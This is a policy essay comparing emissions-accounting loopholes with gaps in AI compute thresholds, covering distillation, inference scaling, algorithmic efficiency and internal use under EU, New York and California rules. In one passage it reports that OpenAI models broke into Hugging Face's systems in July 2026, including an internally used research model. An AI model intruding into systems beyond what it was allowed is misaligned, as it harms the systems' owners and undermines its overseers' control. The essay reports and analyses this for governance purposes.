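In 2024 Drax paid £25 million after Ofgem, the energy regulator, found that it had misreported data on its Canadian wood. Ofgem did not find that the wood had broken the sustainability rules. The rules cover matters such as how owners manage the forest and how much fuel the supply chain uses, but they don't limit how long a forest may take to reabsorb the carbon released by burning its wood. Wood can therefore comply even if that takes a long time.

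A new British contract will run from April 2027 to March 2031. It roughly halves the subsidy and subsidises Drax to run at no more than 27 per cent of capacity, less than half its recent level. All of Drax's wood must meet the sustainability criteria, up from 70 per cent, and none may come from primary or old-growth forest. Drax should emit much less, mainly because it will run less often.

The EU tightened its rules in 2023. Member states may no longer subsidise energy from stumps, roots, or logs good enough for sawmills or other industry. They also may not give new support to plants that burn forest wood to produce only electricity, with exceptions for coal regions and for plants that capture their CO2.

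The EU has also partly filled in the missing land entry. The country that supplies the wood should belong to the Paris Agreement and either count harvests towards its climate target or have laws that protect forest carbon. If it doesn't, the buyer can instead show that forests in the sourcing area maintain their carbon over the long term. Buyers of American wood now have to do this. Wood that meets either test still counts as zero in the carbon market.

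### Teachers and students

Distillation trains a small AI model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary training, the data shows only which word came next in a text. A teacher can also supply the probability it gives to every other word, so the student learns more from each sentence. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 40 per cent fewer parameters and took 3 per cent as much computation to train. The British government's guidance *AI insights model distillation* puts the typical saving in computing resources at 80 to 95 per cent compared with large frontier models.

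Suppose a teacher model takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train and its student takes 5 × 10^24. The teacher is at five times the European threshold of 10^25, while the student is at half the threshold, even though much of its ability comes from the teacher's training.

Meta's Llama 4 models come close to this example. Meta distilled two smaller models from a much larger one called Behemoth. Applying the 6 × N × D formula to Meta's published figures gives about 5 × 10^25 operations for Behemoth and between 2 and 4 × 10^24 for each of the smaller models.

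Companies have a good commercial reason to distill models, because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Most distillation is therefore drift rather than gaming. But a developer could also use distillation to stay below a threshold, and a regulator would find it hard to tell which was happening.

### What the EU counts

Distillation takes computation to train the teacher, to run it to produce outputs, and to train the student on those outputs. A consultation draft from the Commission's AI Office (2025) said that developers should count activities "directly feeding into the training of the model" and did not exempt teachers. Under the final guidelines, issued three months later, developers need not count the teacher's training.

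They do not exempt the compute used to run the teacher, so their general rule suggests that developers should count it. Processing text takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so running the teacher over as much text as it trained on would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Adding the student's own 0.5 × 10^25 gives 2.2 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold.

The developer could avoid this by using the teacher for only part of the text. If the student trains on as much text as the teacher did, and the teacher processes less than 30 per cent of it, the student's total stays below 10^25. Meta's method is harder to classify because Meta distilled one of the smaller Llama 4 models while the teacher, Behemoth, was still in training. Much of the computation used to run Behemoth was therefore also part of training it.

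The result resembles the EU's treatment of wood pellets. The renewable energy law counts emissions from drying and shipping the pellets but not the carbon released by burning them. Similarly, the AI guidelines apparently count the compute used to run the teacher model but not the compute used to train it.

Lawyers have read the guidelines differently. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), Technology's Legal Edge advised that developers who distil a model must count the original model's compute. The guidelines' explicit exemption contradicts this, but they also treat later development by the same company as part of the original model's life. A model that a company distils from one of its own might therefore inherit the original's status. The answer has mattered more since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose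 fines (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

### When someone else owns the teacher

Suppose an American company trains the teacher with 5 × 10^25 operations and never offers it in Europe. That is half the American threshold of 10^26, so none of the state laws covers the teacher. A second company buys access to the teacher, trains the student and sells it in Europe, where the student is at half the European threshold. Both companies have counted correctly, and neither has any duties under either threshold. Similarly, when wood comes from a country without a binding land target, the emissions from burning it fall under no binding target.

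The second company may not know how much computation was used to train the teacher, since many developers keep that secret. Casper and colleagues propose that developers count the computation behind teachers they train themselves and any outputs they buy, but not behind openly available models from other companies. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported a direct cost of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure excluded the cost of R1, the stronger model from which V3 had partly learned. But DeepSeek had built R1 on an early version of V3, so even a company with complete records would struggle to divide the computation between the two.

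*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) offers a way around the missing records by recommending that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a model learns from another. The student in the example would then count as 5 × 10^25 operations and cross the European threshold. Like an emission factor, the multiplier would be easy to apply but wrong in many individual cases. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that current estimates of the savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them.

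### Why New York dropped its distillation clause

According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original RAISE Act covered any model that a developer made by distilling a frontier model into a smaller one with similar capabilities. A model distilled this way from one trained with more than 10^26 operations would have counted as a frontier model, however few operations its own training used.

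The March 2026 amendment removed the clause, apparently as part of a wider bargain. In December 2025, Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing the whole text with California's, which has no such clause. The clause was meant to reach companies such as DeepSeek, and one of Lapowsky's anonymous sources complained that its removal "let China off the hook".

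Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) gives the industry's argument that matching California would provide the consistent rules that companies operating in several states need. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's state senate sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that legislators "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. Neither the argument nor the pressure is evidence that the clause was unworkable.

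It had weaknesses. Regulators would have had to find out which teacher model a developer had used and decide what "similar capabilities" meant. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A small company with a cheap and capable student model would therefore have been exempt.

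### Where the comparison with wood breaks down

Unlike CO2, which warms the planet whether or not anyone records it, the operations used to train a teacher model do no harm in themselves. One teacher can also train a hundred students, whereas a tree can release its carbon only once. If every student had to add the teacher's full total, the accounts would count the same training a hundred times. A weak model built to run on a phone would also count as a frontier model because it had learned from one.

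Adding the teacher's compute is therefore a poor remedy, even though leaving it out hides something important. A regulator can test what the student can do, whereas nobody can tell from chimney emissions whether a forest would have kept growing. The Commission could use such a test to designate the student despite its low compute total. The three American states have no such power, so the missing compute matters more under their laws.

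A teacher model's computation does not grow back as trees do, so distillation has no equivalent of carbon debt. Even a full safety assessment of the teacher does not cover the student, which may have learned the teacher's skills without its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The student's developer would therefore need to test it separately.

### Research, military and internal use

Some exemptions leave a whole activity out of an account, whatever its size. Under Kyoto's accounting rules, national totals left out CO2 from biomass and emissions from multilateral operations, including joint military missions. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that also sells such a system to civilians loses the exemption.

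The AI Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. New York exempts universities and Empire AI, a research partnership between the state and private institutions. These exemptions probably exclude few models at present, because very few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

Internal use by companies matters more, because a model that is never sold can still have large effects. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that the company used only internally. Developers also use unreleased models to help build their successors.

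The AI Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the European market. Its preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. A preamble guides interpretation but cannot create a duty by itself, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the duties cover a systemic-risk model used only internally.

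The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others. Using an unreleased teacher to train a student sold in Europe fits that description fairly well. On this reading, the company selling the student in the example would have systemic-risk duties for its teacher, even though the student stayed below the threshold. This reading is less convincing if another company owns the teacher and sells nothing in Europe.

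California's and New York's reporting duties explicitly cover internal use, but only above 10^26 operations, so they would not apply to this teacher model either.

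## Unmeasured methane and uncounted inference compute

Operators of wood-burning power stations know roughly how much CO2 their chimneys emit, even though they report it as zero. Oil and gas companies often don't know how much methane escapes from their wells, tanks and pipes, because they calculate the amount from averages. AI laws have a comparable gap. They count the computing operations used to train a model but not those used for inference, when the trained model answers questions or carries out tasks. Extra inference can make the same model considerably more capable.

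### How inventories estimate methane

Methane is the main component of natural gas. To estimate how much of it the industry loses, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts equipment and activities, multiplies each count by an average leak, and adds up the results. According to Rutherford and colleagues' *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions inventories* (2021), the agency scales up measurements of components such as valves and seals, and of activities such as completing a well.

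Suppose a region has 1,000 well sites. At 990 of them the equipment works normally, and each site leaks 1 kilogram of methane an hour. At the other ten, a tank hatch has stuck open or a flare has gone out, and each site leaks 200 kilograms an hour. The true total is 2,990 kilograms an hour. An inventory that multiplies the number of sites by the leak rate of an ordinary site gives 1,000, about a third of the true total, because it misses the higher leak rates at the 1 per cent of sites that emit two-thirds of the methane.

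Even a team that visits 30 of these sites at random will miss all ten large leaks about three times in four and again estimate 1,000 kilograms. If it finds one, its estimate will be about 7,600 kilograms, more than double the truth. Over many surveys these errors would cancel out, so the rarity of large leaks alone can't explain why official figures are consistently too low.

*Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza et al., 2018) suggests some reasons why on-site measurements can miss methane. Large leaks are difficult and sometimes dangerous to measure up close. Researchers also need the company's permission to enter a site, and companies with clean sites are probably more willing to give it. Workers may fix faults when they know a measurement team is coming. Many large leaks are also intermittent, so a team may visit when the site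 isn't leaking.

### Measuring whole sites

To avoid these problems, Alvarez and colleagues relied mainly on measurements taken downwind of whole sites, with little or no warning to the operators. Scaled up to the whole country, these measurements gave 13 million tonnes of methane for 2015, against 8.1 million in the EPA's inventory. The higher figure equals 2.3 per cent of all the gas produced. Most of the gap was at production sites, where the team estimated 7.6 million tonnes and the EPA 3.5 million. Estimates from aircraft and other atmospheric measurements over nine producing areas agreed with the site-based ones within the margins of error.

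Old emission factors did not seem to be the main problem, since the production total changed by only about 10 per cent when the team put newer component measurements into an EPA-style inventory. The team instead blames malfunctions, citing an aerial infrared survey of about 8,000 sites. Roughly 4 per cent of the sites had large visible plumes, and nine-tenths of those plumes came from tank hatches and vents. The survey did not detect emissions from pneumatic controllers or equipment leaks, the two largest sources in the EPA's inventory.

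Some large releases are planned, for example when operators clear liquid from a well. Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017), in *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, tested whether these could explain the gap in the Barnett Shale, a gas field in Texas. They simulated emissions from every component, which added up to only two-thirds of the total measured at the sites. Planned releases happened less than a tenth as often as needed to explain the rest.

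Rutherford and colleagues are more optimistic about counting components. They built an inventory from a larger set of component measurements, and it matched the site-based estimates. Tanks and equipment leaks accounted for most of the difference from the EPA's estimate. The method can therefore work, but someone still has to find and measure enough failing equipment.

The largest survey so far is Sherwin and colleagues' *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (2024). It combines 15 aerial campaigns over six regions that produce 52 per cent of America's onshore oil and 29 per cent of its gas. Aircraft miss small leaks, so the researchers added simulated estimates of them. Losses ranged from 0.75 per cent of gas production in one region to more than 9 per cent in another. The average was about 3 per cent, roughly three times the government's estimate.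 The Environmental Defense Fund later measured emissions at more than four times the EPA figure.

These ratios come from different places, years and methods, so they don't show that leaks are growing. The Environmental Defense Fund campaigns for stricter methane rules and employs Alvarez, but scientists from two federal agencies also worked on the 2018 study. The evidence that the inventory was too low is strong, but the size of the error is less certain. The ratios differ enough between regions that a national average can be badly wrong for any one of them.

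### Flares that burn less than assumed

Oil wells often bring up gas that costs more to capture than it would earn. Companies burn it in a flare, which turns most of the methane into CO2, a much weaker greenhouse gas. Inventories generally assume that flares stay lit and destroy 98 per cent of the methane.

Genevieve Plant and colleagues tested this with 13 flights over three basins that account for more than 80 per cent of American flaring. University of Michigan's *Flaring allows more methane into the atmosphere than we thought* (2022) describes how the aircraft crossed the plumes downwind of the flares and measured CO2 and methane together. A flare that works well produces a large rise in CO2 and a small one in methane, so the ratio shows how much gas it has destroyed. Between 3 and 5 per cent of flares were unlit, and many of the others burned poorly. Overall, flares destroyed about 91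 per cent of the methane.

If flares destroy 91 per cent of methane rather than 98 per cent, the share that escapes rises from 2 to about 9 per cent. The University of Michigan's *Fugitive Emissions from Flaring* estimates that flares in the United States release 490,000 tonnes of methane, about five times the 100,000 tonnes implied by the usual assumption of 98 per cent.

### Venting and hidden flames

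A company with a stuck hatch is losing gas it might have sold, and the low factor is a fault in the inventory, so none of this is gaming yet. Gaming begins when a company moves counted emissions to a place where nobody counts them.

Flaring rules can encourage this, because satellites easily detect a flame by its heat, while unburned methane is much harder to see. A company under pressure to flare less can put out the flame and release the gas unburned, which is called venting. At the flare efficiency that Plant's team measured, sending a tonne of methane to a flare warms the planet over a century about as much as 5 tonnes of CO2, while venting it warms the planet about as much as 28 tonnes. If a rule stops a company from flaring 100 tonnes of methane, venting more than about 18 of them does more harm to the climate than flaring all 100, even if the other 82 stay in the ground.

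Turkmenistan is the clearest case. In *Satellites Detect Abatable Super-Emissions in One of the World's Largest Methane Hotspot Regions*, Irakulis-Loitxate, Guanter and colleagues (2022) used several satellites to search the country's west coast for large emitters active between 2017 and 2020. They found 29, of which 24 were unlit flares venting gas. Three of these were lit at the start of the period and vented gas after going out, and at least six others had burned gas in earlier years. Flaring in these fields fell by more than 90 per cent between 2012 and 2020. A record based on flames alone would have shown this as a large improvement, even though some former flares were venting gas.

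The satellite data don't show why flaring gave way to venting. At one site the flame disappeared in July 2018 and large methane plumes appeared only a year later, so the switch may not have been deliberate. A flare can also go out because nobody maintains it. The OECD attributes the change to a ban on continuous flaring that came without tougher limits on venting. But Turkmen rules also prohibited continuous venting, according to Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues, so the most frequent emitters were probably breaking the law. Their venting would then be a failure of enforcement rather than gaming, which is lawful.

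Evidence from other countries is weaker. Raphael Calel and Paasha Mahdavi studied flaring policies and, according to a brief from the 2035 Initiative, found "suggestive evidence" that producers might be venting gas instead, even where the policies seemed to have reduced flaring. Benini's *How to eliminate natural gas flaring & venting without causing a political backfire* goes further and states that producers intentionally vent some of the gas they would have flared without regulation.

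A regulator would have trouble proving this against a particular company. Benini, Dotti and colleagues point out in *A Low-Cost Policy for Reducing Methane Emissions in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2025) that deliberate venting is hard to distinguish from leaks, and that a company can say it released the gas for safety. Their model therefore assumes that regulators only sometimes learn that venting was intentional. Companies clearly have a motive and an opportunity to vent gas instead of flaring it, and this switch has sometimes happened, but there is little direct evidence that they planned it.

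Companies can also hide flaring from the satellites that track it by burning the gas in an enclosed combustor, which is a flare inside a metal chamber. Brown and Last (2024) reported for the Guardian that companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Norway appeared to have installed such equipment. Eric Kort, who led the research project behind the American flare measurements, told the newspaper that people don't complain about a flare they can't see (e-mc2.gr, *New Big Oil Tech Masks Climate-Busting Methane Flares from Satellites*, 2024). The industry promotes the combustors as clean, safe and efficient, according to Common Dreams.

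Here too, the effect is better documented than the intent. *Global gas flaring volumes may be underestimated* (Seymour, Xie and Kang, 2025) compared satellite data for Western Canada with company reports from 2012 to 2023. Companies reported 2.3 times as much flaring as the satellites detected, mainly because satellites missed small and medium flares. Enclosed combustors hid about 17 per cent of the reported volume, a share that could be calculated only because the companies had declared the gas. Enclosing a flame therefore did not lower Canada's official count, but it would in a country that relies on satellites.

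The best-known global flaring figures come from the World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* (2026). It uses satellite data to estimate that companies flared 167 billion cubic metres of gas in 2025, the third annual rise in a row. It credits the United States with the largest reduction of any country, 7 per cent. When a flame disappears, satellites cannot show whether the company sold the gas, vented it or enclosed the flare. For the United States, the World Bank points to a new pipeline in the Permian Basin, which is good evidence that companies sold at least some of the gas.

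### Methane rules in 2026

The EU is replacing assumed factors with measurements. Under its 2024 methane regulation, oil and gas companies could use generic factors in their first reports, due in August 2025. By February 2026 they had to quantify emissions from each source at the sites they operate. From February 2027 they must also measure whole sites and investigate any significant difference between the site-level and source-level totals. The regulation restricts both routine flaring and venting, which removes the reward for switching from one to the other. Europe imports most of the gas it burns, and from January 2027 importers must show that new supply contracts require equivalent monitoring.

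The United States began a similar change in 2024, when the EPA revised its rules to make companies report individual releases of 100 kilograms of methane an hour or more from January 2025. This threshold covers the ten bad sites in the example. Congress then postponed a charge on excess methane until 2034, and in September 2025 the EPA proposed suspending most oil and gas reporting until 2034 as well.

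The United Nations alerts governments when satellites detect very large methane leaks, but someone on the ground still has to stop them. *Turkmenistan starts plugging its methane mega-leaks* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Turkmenistan had stopped eight of these leaks, while the United States had received 138 alerts and answered none.

### What a model can do after training

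Training compute stops growing when the developer stops changing the model. Running the model takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it did, so a 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10^14 operations. If the model wrote 100,000 reasoning tokens before answering, those would use about 8 × 10^16. Neither amount counts toward the total used in the laws.

Extra inference compute can improve results by letting a model trained to reason write out intermediate steps, notice a mistake and try another approach. Developers can also have a model attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts have a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer. But someone or something has to recognise the correct answer, so repeated sampling works best for tasks like writing computer code, where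 a program can test each attempt.

Tools also help, because a model that can run code or search the web can check its work and look up what it doesn't know. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude model far better at programming by giving it access to outside tools and data. This improvement came from the product's design and required no additional training compute.

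In Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o and o1, reasoning training and longer inference together raised the score on a set of hard mathematics problems from 50 to 95 per cent, in addition to the gain on science questions described earlier. The comparison doesn't show how much inference contributed, because o1 had also received reinforcement learning. A chart from OpenAI is better evidence of the effect of inference, since it shows o1's score on a difficult mathematics exam rising as the model gets more inference compute.

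### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, was early to describe the consequences for regulation. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. He uses about five times as a rule of thumb. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform roughly like one trained with 10^27.

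Applied to a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold, the same range gives these results:

| If 10 times the inference is worth | Extra inference needed to match a 10^25 model | Extra inference needed to match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the training | 4 times | 400 times |
| 5 times the training | 2.7 times | About 70 times |
| 10 times the training | 2 times | 20 times |

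In every row, matching a model at the European threshold takes little extra inference. Matching one at the American threshold takes much more, and the amount varies twentyfold depending on the exchange rate between training and inference compute. Nobody knows that rate precisely, and it differs by task. Ord expects larger gains on problems that take people a long time or have answers that are easy to check, and smaller gains on tasks that depend on intuition.

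He says many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more inference adds nothing until researchers find a better method. He also says an older model given 100,000 times its normal compute might waste most of it. But the plateaus have been moving to higher levels of compute. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

The other limit is cost, because a developer pays for training once but pays for inference for every answer. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one that uses 10,000 times as much inference compute costs $100. A company couldn't offer that to millions of people for everyday questions. Ord adds that if each task takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks at once.

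High inference costs make harm that depends on very wide use less likely. But someone planning an attack may need only a few good answers, and $100 each would not put them off. High costs therefore protect least against the kind of misuse that the AI laws are mainly meant to prevent.

Developers can also use inference to train models. Ord describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go. At each move, the program ran its model thousands of times to search through possible continuations. It then trained the model to predict the results of the search, which improved the model's initial choice of moves, and repeated the cycle. Similarly, a language-model developer can have a model work on problems at length and train the next model on the best answers. The Commission's rules count the compute used to generate private training data, so the European total would include some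 of this inference, but not inference for customers.

### Gaming or drift

Most of this shift looks like drift. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, almost a year before the European duties began and before any of the three states had enacted its law. Ord cites reports that developers were getting disappointing results from larger pre-training runs, and inference gave them another way to improve their products. It also let them charge customers more for harder work. OpenAI charged ten times its usual rate for access to the version that used the most inference.

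A developer could still use inference to game a threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that Pistillo and Villalobos list unusually heavy inference among four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below the threshold. According to the middle row of the table, a developer that stopped at 5 × 10^24 operations could make up the difference by using 2.7 times as much compute on every answer. For a popular product, the extra compute would soon cost more than the notification and testing it avoided. Companies with many users normally have an incentive to do the opposite and train a model for longer so that each answer is cheaper. Relying on heavy inference makes more sense for a specialised model with few users.

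Lowering the training threshold would be a clumsy way to correct for drift, even though updating a number is the usual remedy. The same model may be harmless when it gives a short answer and dangerous when it has a month of computation and a set of tools, so no single training figure describes both cases. Ord suggests a second threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to make good use of long inference. He concedes that this would make the rule more complicated and less clear-cut. Reasoning training is now so common among leading models that the lower figure would in practice become the main threshold.

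### Whether inference can be metered

Inference is in one respect easier to measure than methane, because AI companies already count tokens to bill customers, while no meter records what leaks from a stuck hatch. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and judged that fifteen rely on technology a major provider already uses commercially, but that many of the twenty mechanisms are far from reliable enough for a regulator. None of the twenty was adequate against a government that runs the model itself and wants to deceive inspectors.

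Anyone with the right instrument can measure a methane plume from an aircraft in public airspace, but outsiders have no equivalent way to measure inference compute. A data centre's electricity use or heat gives a rough idea of how hard its chips are working, but not whether they are training a model, answering homework questions or designing a toxin. A regulator would have to depend on the provider's records or on equipment inside the building.

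A total would also be less informative than it is for methane, because most inference is harmless. Suppose a provider answers 10 million ordinary questions a day with 1,000 tokens each, and one customer spends 100 million tokens on a single problem. That customer adds 1 per cent to the day's total, too little to notice. Records for each customer would make the job stand out, much as measuring individual sites reveals the few that leak 200 kilograms. But a large leak is almost always a fault, while most large inference jobs are probably legitimate work such as research or software development. To identify the harmful ones, somebody would have to look at what the customers were asking.

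That raises the privacy problem Ansari discusses, since monitoring individual queries intrudes on users in a way that monitoring a training run does not. A customer could also split a job across many accounts to stay below any limit. Ord's more basic objection is that training thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, while a limit on inference would regulate what people do with them, which is a much larger task for a government.

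Metering would fail for models that people can download and run on their own machines. Ansari's ratings cover major commercial providers and treat local use as a gap. The gap may be modest for the most capable models, because anyone who runs one at home must supply all the inference compute. Ord expects heavy inference to make downloadable models less attractive for that reason. But a criminal with enough money could rent chips and run the model privately, and the owner of the chips might see only that they were in use.

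A meter could therefore help commercial providers find unusually large jobs, but it would be a poor trigger for legal duties. Epoch AI's suggestion to combine compute thresholds with capability tests fits the problem better. The methane studies improved on the inventories by measuring whole sites in operation, including their faults. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to test the model with the tools and amount of inference that a determined user could afford, and to report that amount with the score.

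## Intensity targets and the weakening of fixed compute thresholds

Even an accurate count can mislead if its meaning changes from year to year. Many countries and companies have promised to cut their emissions per unit of output, which can fall for decades while their total emissions rise. AI laws have almost the reverse problem, because their thresholds stay at a fixed number of operations while developers learn to build better models with the same amount of compute.

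### How a country can meet its target and emit more

An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output, such as tonnes of CO2 per million dollars of gross domestic product (GDP). Total emissions are the product of the two:

emissions = intensity × output

Suppose a country cuts its intensity by 4 per cent a year while its economy grows by 6 per cent. Its emissions rise by about 1.8 per cent a year (0.96 × 1.06 = 1.0176). After ten years, intensity is down by a third and emissions are up by 19 per cent. Emissions would fall only if the economy grew by less than about 4.2 per cent a year.

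President George W. Bush chose an intensity target in February 2002, a year after he rejected the Kyoto Protocol. The United States was to cut its greenhouse gas intensity by 18 per cent in ten years. His administration's own forecast had intensity falling by 14 per cent without any new policy, so the target required only 4 percentage points more. With the economic growth expected at the time, the country could have met the target while increasing its emissions by about 12 per cent. Emissions were actually lower in 2012 than in 2002, mainly because of the financial crisis and because cheap shale gas replaced coal.

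### China's five-year plans

In 2009 China promised to cut its CO2 per unit of GDP by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. The government reported a cut of 48.4 per cent, but the economy had more than tripled, so emissions rose by more than two-thirds. This was not gaming, because China had said openly that it expected to emit more, and it improved its efficiency by more than it had promised.

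Its five-year plans contain shorter targets of the same kind:

| Plan | Target for CO2 per unit of GDP | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 17% cut | About 20% |
| 2016–2020 | 18% cut | 18.8% |
| 2021–2025 | 18% cut | 17.7% |
| 2026–2030 | 17% cut | – |

The 17.7 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with China's own yearly statistics, which showed cuts of 3.8 per cent in 2021, 0.8 per cent in 2022, nothing in 2023 and 3.4 per cent in 2024. Together these come to just under 8 per cent, so intensity would have had to drop by almost 11 per cent in 2025 alone to reach 17.7 per cent. The government therefore almost certainly changed the calculation. Most likely, officials now include CO2 from industrial processes, mainly cement-making, which shrank along with China's construction industry. Revised GDP and energy data may explain some of the remaining gap.

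Including cement makes the account more complete, so the change is defensible, but it also makes a later pledge easier to meet. China has pledged to bring its intensity at least 65 per cent below the 2005 level by 2030. Starting from the new figure, a further cut of 17 per cent would bring it almost exactly to that target. If the cut in the previous plan had been 12 per cent, China would now need a further cut of about 23 per cent.

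Under the 2026–2030 plan, emissions can still rise if the economy grows by more than 3.8 per cent a year. At 5 per cent growth, they could be about 6 per cent higher in 2030 than in 2025. In 2025 China promised for the first time to cut its total emissions, by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035, a target that economic growth cannot loosen.

### The case for intensity targets

Governments set targets years ahead without knowing how fast their economies will grow. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes, expects 20 per cent growth over five years and wants its emissions to stay level. It can cap them at 100 million tonnes or promise to cut intensity by 16.7 per cent. The two promises are equivalent if the forecast is right, but they come apart if it is wrong:

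| Actual growth over five years | Emissions allowed under the intensity target (million tonnes) | Intensity cut needed under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.5 | 4.8% |
| 20% | 100 | 16.7% |
| 35% | 112.5 | 25.9% |

A fixed emissions cap is expensive to meet in a boom and nearly free in a slump. Russia's Kyoto target was its 1990 emissions level, and its economy had since collapsed, so it held a huge surplus of allowances that did not come from climate policy. An intensity target requires about the same improvement in efficiency whatever the rate of growth. It may be the only kind of target that a poor country will accept if it fears that a cap would limit its development. But if growth is faster than expected, an intensity target allows more emissions than expected.

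A similar argument applies to companies. An efficient steelmaker that takes customers from a dirtier rival emits more but lowers emissions overall, and an intensity target doesn't penalise it. But a company can also lower its average by adding clean products. Shell's main target covers emissions per unit of energy sold, including what customers emit when they burn its fuels. Suppose a company sells 100 units of oil and gas at 80 grams of CO2 each, then adds 25 units of wind power. Its average falls by 20 per cent, from 80 to 64 grams, even though it sells as much oil and gas as before.

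In March 2024 Shell weakened its 2030 goal from a 20 per cent cut to a 15 to 20 per cent cut, measured from 2016, and dropped its goal of a 45 per cent cut by 2035. It also announced an ambition to cut customers' total emissions from its oil products by 15 to 20 per cent between 2021 and 2030. Selling more wind power would not help Shell achieve that ambition.

### Effective compute

A model's abilities depend on how much computation went into training it and on how well the developer used that computation. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

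effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Efficiency here is the factor by which the computation needed to reach a given performance has fallen since a reference year. If methods have become four times as efficient since 2023, a model trained with 10^25 operations today has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 in 2023 terms. The AI laws limit only the number of operations, so as efficiency rises, developers can train more capable models without crossing a threshold.

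In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used data on about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how fast efficiency grows. The data included each model's date, number of parameters, amount of training data and prediction errors on standard texts. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two improvements multiply. If parameters and tokens each became twice as useful every 16 months, the compute needed for a given performance would halve every eight months.

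"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At eight months per halving, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 22.6 in three years. A model that took 10^25 operations to train at the start would then take about 4.4 × 10^23, less than a twentieth of the European threshold. Across the confidence interval, the figure ranges from 7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24.

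Ho and colleagues warn against extrapolating the trend too far. Over nine years it implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, which they never observed directly between any two models. Some improvements may also help only large models. On the other hand, the estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out what developers have since gained from reasoning training and tools.

### Disputes about the rate

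Newer estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used test scores instead of prediction errors to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. It used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability rises with compute when a developer's methods stay the same, and attributed the remaining improvement to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, but the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Much of that spread comes from the choice of Llama generation. Ability rose less with extra compute in the Llama 3.1 family, so using that family attributes more of the progress to better methods.

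Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question whether there is a single rate of algorithmic progress. They trained small models with old and new methods and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate savings. They then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with its main predecessor at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they raised the level of performance both had to reach.

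Their results, extrapolated to the largest compute budgets of 2023, imply that better methods have reduced the compute needed about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Most of this reduction comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scale. For a training run of only 10^16 operations, the total reduction could be as little as 20-fold. If this is right, better methods have helped small developers much less than large ones, and a threshold stays effective against a small laboratory for longer than the eight-month figure suggests.

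But the largest model in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 14,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues also cover methods only up to 2023. They cite an estimate that the later move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress among leading models to greater training compute, which rose nearly 5,000-fold for the top models over the period it covers. That increase was far larger than the efficiency gains from methods that all developers shared. Among smaller models, however, shared methods and each company's private know-how mattered much more. Smaller models are more relevant to a compute threshold because it fails when models below it become dangerous.

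The table applies these annual rates for three years to a model that first took 10^25 operations:

| Estimate | Annual saving | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
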